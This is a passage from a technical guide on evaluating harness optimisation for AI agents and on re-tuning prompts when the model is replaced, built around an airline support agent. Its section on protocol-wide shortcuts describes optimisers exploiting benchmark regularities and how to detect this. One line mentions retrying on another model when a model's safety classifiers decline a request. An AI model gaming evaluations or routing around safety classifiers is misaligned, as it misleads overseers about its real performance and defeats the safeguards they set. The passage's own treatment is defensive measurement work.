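A search uses many rollouts that could instead go to more attempts at each task. A matched-budget comparison gives every method the same number of rollouts and the same feedback. *Rethinking the Evaluation* ran this comparison on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with the same three models, allowing each method five rollouts per task and averaging two runs.

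- With *parallel attempts*, the agent tries the task five times independently, and one attempt is chosen.
- With *sequential attempts*, the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- With *harness evolution*, a model rewrites one harness for all tasks after each of five rounds.
- With *per-task rewriting*, a model rewrites the harness after each attempt at a task, for that task alone. The paper calls this harness scaling.

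In the first setting, the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests, and the model itself picked the best parallel attempt. In the second, the methods used the tests both for feedback and to pick the attempt that counted. The table shows the average success rate over the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
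| Parallel attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential attempts | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task rewriting | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The paper concludes that harness evolution does no better than simply trying again. How well does that hold up?

Start with the gap of 4.9 points between parallel attempts and harness evolution without tests. Each average rests on $89 \times 3 \times 2 = 534$ graded results, so the standard error of the gap is

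$$\sqrt{\frac{0.723 \times 0.277}{534} + \frac{0.674 \times 0.326}{534}} \approx 0.028$$

The gap is 1.75 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time. That figure may be too high, because all the methods faced the same tasks, which removes some of the noise. It may also be too low, because an evolved harness affects all 89 tasks at once and there were only six searches (three models, two runs), so a couple of unlucky searches could have lowered the whole average. The paper also describes GPT-5.4 as dropping sharply under harness evolution, from 75.3% to 69.7%, but that drop is only 1.2 standard errors. Harness evolution probably did not help GPT-5.4, but the data don't show that it did harm.

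The gap with tests, 82.0 against 69.7, is far too large for chance, but the two figures measure different things. The benchmark's own tests chose the parallel attempt, so 82.0 is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solved, while 69.7 is the success rate of a single attempt. If harness evolution is also scored on whether any of its five attempts succeeded, it reaches 79.0, and the gap shrinks to 1.2 standard errors. Choosing among five attempts this way helps a user who already has tests for the correct answer, but not the airline, which has no way to know which of five replies to a customer is right.

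Five parallel attempts also cost five times as much as one on every new task, while a search is paid for once. For the airline, five attempts would cost 50 cents per request instead of 10. Five rounds of harness evolution on the 50 learning requests would cost 25 dollars, plus the model that writes the edits. The extra 40 cents per request for parallel attempts would exceed that 25 dollars after 63 requests. Besides, the airline can't hold five conversations with one customer and keep the best. It needs to know whether one attempt succeeds more often with the new harness than with the old. In the table that difference is 2.1 points with tests and −0.8 without, and on the 34 held-out tasks it is zero. These results are the study's strongest evidence against harness evolution, stronger than the comparison with parallel attempts.

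The researchers tested only one method, AHE, with its web-searching agent switched off. They ran each task once per round instead of twice and stopped after five rounds, where Lin and colleagues ran ten. Weaker feedback could have made the search worse. When they repeated the experiment with ten rounds for Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness still gained nothing on the held-out tasks (63.0% against 63.3%). The choice of benchmark may matter more. The researchers acknowledge that a shell and a short prompt already solve most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, which leaves little for a better harness to improve.

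Matching budgets also requires counting them in the same unit. Zhang and colleagues report that HarnessCompass needed 5 rounds and AHE needed 20. But in their published algorithm, each HarnessCompass round runs three harnesses on the 50 learning tasks (the current one and two rewrites), while each AHE round runs one. By that count, HarnessCompass ran through the learning tasks 15 times and AHE 20 times, a much smaller saving than 5 rounds against 20.

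#### Where rewriting the harness won

The same researchers then tried long games, where they expected a better harness to matter. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent played the 25 public games with up to 2,000 actions in each. The rewriting started from a strong harness called VISTA, with its memory switched off, and produced a separate harness for each game.

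| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA without memory, harness fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent may write notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent may also write tools and other parts | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The last row is about 80% higher than the first for both models. With Opus 4.8, the average gain per game is 34 points with a standard error of about 7, so it is very unlikely to be luck. In the game tr87, GPT-5.6 Terra with notes alone cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions because it kept misreading the size of some symbols. When it could write code, it built a tool to compare the symbols and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

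The scoring rule enlarges the gain. A level's score is the squared ratio of a person's number of actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the points. The number of levels completed rose by less than 40% for both models. The budget was also equal only in game actions. It didn't count runs of self-written tools, which Opus 4.8 made 132 times per game. The advantage might be smaller if the budget included computing.

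On five longer strategy and simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark, with a budget of 12 hours per game, per-task rewriting beat sequential attempts by 13.3% with Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4 (11% on average), though GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five. These games are long enough for the agent to write a tool early and use it many times, unlike the airline's six-step conversations.

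### Repeated runs

An optimiser makes random choices, so a second search may return a much better or worse harness. Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured this at Airbnb in *Beyond Prompts*. They ran each optimiser up to four times on each of four different splits of the tasks. On the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, every search had 20 tasks for learning, 20 for selection and 74 held out. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four conversations for that task. The starting harness solved 18.2%.

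The team reports the average gain, the average for the worst of the four divisions, and a measure called *reliable lift*. Reliable lift represents the case where a builder runs several searches and deploys the harness with the best selection score.

1. Record the selection score and the held-out gain of every search.
2. Work out how many searches, $N$, the budget allows.
3. Draw $N$ of the recorded searches at random, with repeats allowed, and take the one with the highest selection score.
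4. Write down its held-out gain.
5. Do this 5,000 times. The reliable lift is the 5th percentile of the gains, so only one choice in 20 turns out worse.

An invented example shows what this adds to an average. Suppose the airline has run eight searches. Seven gained 8 points on held-out requests, and the eighth lost 5 but had the highest selection score. The average gain is 6.4 points. If the airline runs two searches, the bad one is among them with probability $1 - (7/8)^2 = 23\%$, and the airline then deploys it, so the reliable lift is −5. With eight searches the probability is 66%. When the selection score is misleading, running more searches makes the outcome worse.

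The table shows four of the optimisers on the shop tasks, in points gained on the held-out tasks.

| Optimiser | Average gain | Best search | Worst division | Reliable lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, prompts only | −4.7 | 1.4 | −12.2 | −9.5 |
| Hill climbing, prompts and code | 3.2 | 23.0 | −13.5 | −1.2 |
| MIPROv2, prompts and code | 8.3 | 19.5 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| PRISM, prompts and code | 14.9 | 21.6 | 5.4 | 10.1 |

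Hill climbing, which keeps one harness and accepts any edit that raises the selection score, found the best harness. A paper covering only that search would have reported a 23-point gain.

PRISM, the Airbnb team's own optimiser, groups failures by cause and fixes each group by editing either the prompt or the code around the tools. That code may only correct a malformed argument (as in the airline's date fix), block a call with an error message, or block it until some condition holds. Without sorting failures by cause, PRISM's average gain fell to 5.4 points. When it could write any code, the search became less dependable and the average gain fell to 4.7 points.

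These estimates have two weaknesses. Each row is based on at most 16 searches, so its 5th percentile depends on the one or two worst results. Zhao and colleagues also discarded searches whose final harness crashed, looped or ran out of time on more than half of its learning tasks, treating these as infrastructure failures. A bad harness can cause the same problems, so this rule may exclude some of the failures that the measure is meant to detect.

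Repeating a 1,000-rollout search four times would cost the airline $400. If that is too much, it should at least run the winning harness and the old one several times on the held-out requests, and claim only that this one harness is better.

### A changed test protocol

Some shortcuts also work on held-out tasks. Suppose the programmer who prepared the airline's 200 test requests copied the flight lists from old booking records, which always put the flight the customer took first. An optimiser could then add the rule "offer the first flight in the list". The rule would work on the learning, selection and held-out requests but fail with real customers.

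In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a benchmark-wide shortcut. It exploits a regularity in the *protocol*, the way the benchmark presents its tasks (file names, the order of search results, the layout of tool output). The leaked fixes in SWE-Bench Pro were one such regularity, because held-out tasks leaked their answers in the same place as the other tasks.

To expose such a shortcut, the builder changes the protocol and leaves the tasks and answers alone. For the airline, that means shuffling the flight lists. The measure is how much of the gain disappears:

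$$\Delta = \big[S(H) - S(H_0)\big] - \big[S'(H) - S'(H_0)\big]$$

Here $H_0$ is the old harness, $H$ the new one, $S$ the score under the original protocol and $S'$ the score under the changed one. If the airline's score rises from 60% to 75% with the original lists but falls from 60% to 55% with shuffled ones, $\Delta$ is $15 - (-5) = 20$ points. The formula subtracts the old harness's scores because a new layout may make the tasks harder for any agent. The subtraction also adds noise. With 100 requests per score, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about 10 points, so only a large loss would be visible.

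Zhu and colleagues built this check into the search. One model edits the harness, and a second looks for a protocol change that removes the gain from that edit. Ordinary code confirms that the protocol change leaves the questions, answers, documents and scoring the same. If the gain also disappears on fresh tasks, the protocol change becomes a permanent test condition, under which later edits may lose at most 5 points of their gain.

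They tried this on OfficeQA, whose questions are about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. The first evolved harness told the agent to keep track of units and gained 8.2 points on the learning questions. When the search tool returned the same text in another format, the gain became a loss of 5.1 points. The team conjectures that the harness may have relied on the usual position of the units.

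The results on three of their benchmarks differ in strength:

- *Syn-Ledger* is a set of artificial accounting tasks with shortcuts planted on purpose. A rival optimiser, HarnessEvolve, gained 11.7 points with the shortcuts in place and 3.0 without them. The team's own method, CHASE, gained 5.3 and 23.1. This proves that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points after a change in the formatting of issues and tool output. With 21 tasks and five rollouts each, that fall amounts to 5 rollouts out of 105.
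- On 76 held-out OfficeQA questions, no optimiser clearly improved on the starting harness, which scored 68.0%. CHASE reached 68.9%, while HarnessCompass scored 64.0%, below its starting point, so its ban on task-specific edits did not guarantee a gain there. Zhu and colleagues ran it for only three rounds, on a kind of task it was not designed for.

A harness that performs worse under a changed protocol may not be cheating. If the airline's live booking system is guaranteed to list the cheapest flight first, a harness can reasonably rely on that order, and shuffling the list would lower its score for following a sensible rule. The builder should vary only what the live system doesn't guarantee, such as the order of fields in a tool's reply or the wording of error messages.

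### A second model

The last check runs the finished harness, unchanged, on a model that played no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues took the harness that HarnessCompass had evolved with GPT-5.4 and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate on the 450 held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. This 3.4-point gain is consistent with the improvement carrying over to another model, but it is less than half of GPT-5.4's gain and may be only about one standard error.

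*Evo-Bench* also describes its harnesses as transferable, but it reran the search for each new agent model, so it did not test whether a finished harness transfers. All four of these searches raised the overall score. With GLM-5.2 as the agent's model, however, the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9 even as the total rose by 4.7 points.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated their search for other models. On a benchmark of tool calls, PRISM gained an average of 12 points each with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and 5 with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, but lost 13 with GPT-5 nano. The team suggests that a model needs some minimum skill with tools before a search can dependably improve its harness.

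A gain that disappears on the second model can still be real on the first, so this check mainly helps explain the gain. If both models improve, the new harness probably fixes a problem in the task or the tools, such as an undocumented date format. If only one improves, the harness more likely compensates for a tendency of that model, and the builder should record which model the harness was tuned for. For the airline, running the old and new harnesses on the 100 held-out requests with a second model costs 20 dollars at the usual price per rollout.

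## Re-tuning the agent when the model is replaced

Providers release new models every few months, and the airline will eventually want to switch to a better or cheaper one. The builder or an optimiser chose the agent's instructions, examples and limits based on how well the old model scored with them. On the new model, some may have no effect and others may do harm.

### Why a newer model can do worse with an old prompt

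Changed defaults are the easiest cause to miss. If a request doesn't set the reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 runs it at medium but Claude Fable 5.2 runs it at high, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The builder gets no error, only different costs, waiting times and results. GPT-5.6 writes shorter replies than GPT-5.5 by default, so an old instruction to be concise can make its replies too brief, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.

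Newer models also tend to follow instructions more exactly, including bad ones that an older model might have ignored. *Model migration anti-patterns*, a checklist for developers, lists literal interpretation as the main change in the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in skill files, which an agent loads when a task calls for them. If such a file is unclear or contradicts the user, the model may stop early and ask, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

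Other instructions compensate for a weakness the new model doesn't have. Earlier Claude models used tools too rarely, so builders wrote lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Such lines may make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends plain wording instead.

An instruction can also stop working between two close versions. Fable 5.1 usually follows a request to answer without deliberating, but Fable 5.2 reasons anyway at medium effort and above. This reasoning counts towards the limit on reply length, so an agent with a tight limit can reach it before writing anything to the customer. On Fable 5, instructions to explain the model's internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. A ReAct prompt that requires written thoughts is similar to such an instruction.

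### Measuring the loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this problem model drifting. They compare two prompts on the new model: $p_{\text{old}}$, the best one for the old model, and $p_{\text{new}}$, the best one for the new model itself. If $S(p)$ is the new model's score on a task with prompt $p$, the transfer gap is

$$\Delta = S(p_{\text{old}}) - S(p_{\text{new}})$$

The researchers use an automatic search to approximate both prompts. The table gives their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

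| Model in use | Model the prompt was tuned for | Score with that prompt | Score with its own best prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4o | 92.27% | 98.37% | −6.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-5 | 68.70% | 79.47% | −10.77 |
| GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-70B | 96.95% | 99.39% | −2.44 |

The gaps are equal to about 10, 18 and 4 problems, so the last one is weak evidence. Each gap measures the improvement missed by not re-tuning the prompt, so a negative gap doesn't mean that the switch made the system worse. The prompt tuned for Llama scored 79.47% on Llama and 96.95% on GPT-5, so a builder who moved it to GPT-5 would gain about 17 points and miss two more that re-tuning would have added. Finding out whether the switch did harm also requires comparing the new agent with the old one.

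### Translating prompts with PromptBridge

PromptBridge tries to close the gap without a new search for every task.

1. Choose a few calibration tasks. For each, search for the best prompt for the old model and the best prompt for the new one. The search tests prompts, has a model reflect on the results, and rewrites them.
2. Give each pair of prompts to a strong model, which describes how prompts for the new model systematically differ.
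3. For any other task, give a model the old prompt and this description, and have it write the new prompt. This step needs no test runs on the task.

With o3 as the new model, the translated prompts improved results over the old prompts by 27.39% on SWE-Bench and 39.44% on Terminal-Bench. These are probably relative gains, in which case a score of 30% on SWE-Bench would become about 38%.

The method suits companies with many prompts. It takes $2m$ searches for $m$ calibration tasks, while tuning $n$ prompts directly takes $n$ searches, so it saves searches only if $n > 2m$. A company with 40 prompts and five calibration tasks would run 10 searches instead of 40, though it should still test each translated prompt before using it. The airline has only one agent, so it would do better to tune it directly.

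### What transfers and what does not

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (ICLR 2026) divides a prompt into parts that carry over between models and parts that depend on the model, and searches only over the latter. Each candidate prompt must produce parseable output that fits the required schema and complies with policy. Among those that pass, the search favours accuracy and penalises output that varies from run to run. On 128,000 labelled examples, the translated prompts matched those of human experts with 97% less manual iteration.

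Descriptions of the task's meaning transferred reliably across model families, but rules that enforce an output schema and formatting specific to one provider needed adapting. The examples were all structured predictions, such as filling in fields, whereas an agent's prompt also contains advice on how to work. The laboratories tell builders to reconsider that advice more often than any other part of the prompt.

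| Part of the airline's prompt | Example | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | Basic economy tickets cannot be changed | Keep |
| Interface | The form of tool calls and replies | Check against the provider's guide and adapt |
| Working advice | Look up, search, offer, then change; confirm every detail | Test whether the agent does better without it |

### The laboratories' advice

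In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI told developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family, not a drop-in replacement. It advised them to start with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements, then tune the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that old prompts often prescribe every step because earlier models needed the help, but that such detail can add noise or make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. The guide recommends describing the desired outcome and reserving words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions.

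For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting instead from a prompt that already works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests after each removal. In a sample of OpenAI's own coding runs, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut costs by 33% to 67%. Both approaches are sound, but starting small shows what the model can do unaided, while removing parts shows which parts of the old prompt still matter.

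Anthropic reports a larger cut in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), having removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted rule told the agent to write no comments in code by default. The rule guarded against the incorrect comments older models often wrote, but it was wrong for users who wanted documentation. The new line tells the agent to match the surrounding code. The tests may not catch every loss, since Anthropic's tests had earlier missed the harm done by its 25-word limit.

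The shorter prompt does not suit every model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that Opus 4.8 runs on a prompt of 830 words instead of 2,686, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still get a full 2,094-word version. A builder who moves to a cheaper model may have to restore instructions that were cut. An agent that uses several models can also retry a request on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 when Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline it, so the trimmed prompt has to work on those models too.

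The advice on examples is less consistent. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format and tone in its general guide, but in the 2026 article it found that examples of tool use narrow what its newest models try. OpenAI advises keeping an example only if it expresses a product requirement or corrects a measured weakness, a rule builders can apply with any model.

### When the harness itself is out of date

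Control code can also become outdated. In *Prime Agent*, an open-source harness that Prime Intellect released in August 2026, Karten, Zhang and Thomas argue that most harness designs reflect earlier models. Fixed formats for tool calls, and code that shortens the history when it grows too long, force a current model to work around the harness.

Prime Agent gives the model a single tool, a Python session that stays open throughout the job. The model calls other tools and starts sub-agents by writing code, and it can look up its full history in that session even after the harness has shortened the main context. It can also rewrite its own prompts, skills, memory and sub-agents while it works.

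With Claude Opus 5, Prime Agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules, beating the reported human expert baseline. That score alone doesn't show how much the harness contributed and how much the model did. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on the same benchmark, which leaves almost no room for a better harness to raise the score. The argument about older designs is plausible, but a builder can test it by running the new model in both the old harness and a simple one.

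### A procedure for switching

Suppose the airline has tuned its agent to a success rate of 70% and wants to try a new model. It collects 200 recent requests with known outcomes. It makes decisions using 100 of them (60 flight changes and 40 refunds) and holds out the other 100 for a final test. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Run the old agent again on the 100 requests, because its earlier score may be out of date.
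2. Run the new model with the old set-up unchanged, but write down every setting that used to be a default, such as reasoning effort.
3. Run the new model with a minimal set-up: the goal, the policy and the tool descriptions. The fare and confirmation checks in the booking system stay on throughout.
4. Compare the results by kind of request.
5. Starting from the old set-up, remove one support at a time, then remove all the unnecessary ones together.
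6. Re-optimise only the parts of the job that still do worse than before.

| Set-up | Flight changes (60) | Refunds (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old set-up | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| New model, old set-up | 38 | 20 | 58 |
| New model, minimal set-up | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| New model, trimmed set-up | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| New model, trimmed set-up, new refund notes | 52 | 30 | 82 |

If the airline had stopped after step 2, it would have concluded that the new model was worse. The minimal set-up shows that the model handles flight changes much better without the old supports but needs some of the refund notes. Step 5 identifies which supports to drop.

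| Support removed from the old set-up | Requests lost | Requests gained | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 5 | 59 | Delete |
| Fixed order of steps | 5 | 7 | 60 | Delete |
| "Confirm every detail with the customer" | 2 | 14 | 70 | Delete |
| Refund notes | 9 | 3 | 52 | Keep |

The confirmation line did the most damage, with a gap of $12/\sqrt{16} = 3$ standard deviations. The old model followed it loosely, but the new one asks about the seat, the meal and the spelling of the name until it reaches the 12-step limit. The booking system still requires a recorded "yes", so deleting the line removes no safeguard. The example and the fixed order have no clear effect, and deleting them makes every call cheaper. Removing all three together tests whether one was compensating for another.

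The agent still gets fewer refunds right than it did with the old model, 20 instead of 28. The traces show that one note tells the agent to offer a voucher first, and the new model does so even when the customer is owed cash. The airline tries ten rewrites of the refund notes on the 40 refunds, and the best gets 30 right. Selection bias inflates that figure, so the airline runs the old agent and the final one on the 100 held-out requests before it switches.

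The diagnosis takes 800 rollouts, the rewrites 400 and the final test 200, and together they cost 140 dollars at 10 cents per rollout. A full search with 1,000 rollouts and the same final test would cost 120 dollars. The procedure is not cheaper for an agent this small, but it leaves a shorter prompt and a reason for each remaining line. An airline that can't run that many rollouts can test the supports in groups. *Self-Harness*, in which a model edits its own harness, offers a way to automate the last step.

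### Will better models make harnesses unnecessary?

*The Answer to the Harness Question* (Miessler, 2026) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wavers between believing that the best harness is the smallest one, that companies training a model together with its harness will win, and that harnesses have value independent of the model.

Models have outgrown some of the supports in their harnesses, which is evidence for keeping a harness as small as possible. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate harness to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished a game from screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes harnesses as containing assumptions about what the model can't do, and advises builders to keep testing those assumptions.

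There is also evidence that companies gain from controlling both the model and the harness. Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the harness has changed the instructions, tools or earlier messages mid-conversation but still sends back the model's old reasoning. Builders who use Anthropic's harnesses don't need to change anything, but those who wrote their own must check their code. A harness that adds lessons to the system prompt during a conversation would trigger this error.

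Osmani, by contrast, argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one, though he bases this on experience with his own projects rather than measurements. Lin and colleagues measured that their evolved harness also improved three other models, but all three were weaker than the one it was evolved with, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work with a stronger successor. Anthropic's engineers used prompts and harness design to raise Claude's results on building applications well above the baseline. When those gains levelled off, they turned to a new design with several agents, which suggests that harness work moves to harder tasks as models improve.

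Miessler proposes splitting the harness into what the user wants and how to achieve it, and expects models to take over the second part. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI safety researcher, takes a similar position in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026). She expects many harness improvements to move into the model eventually, but argues that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear" (quoted in NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self-improvement*).

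For the airline, this split explains most of the results above. No model can infer a fare rule that the airline changed this morning, but a good one can work out that it should look up a booking before searching for flights. Permission checks fall outside this split. The airline needs them however good the model is, because they limit the damage when it makes a mistake.
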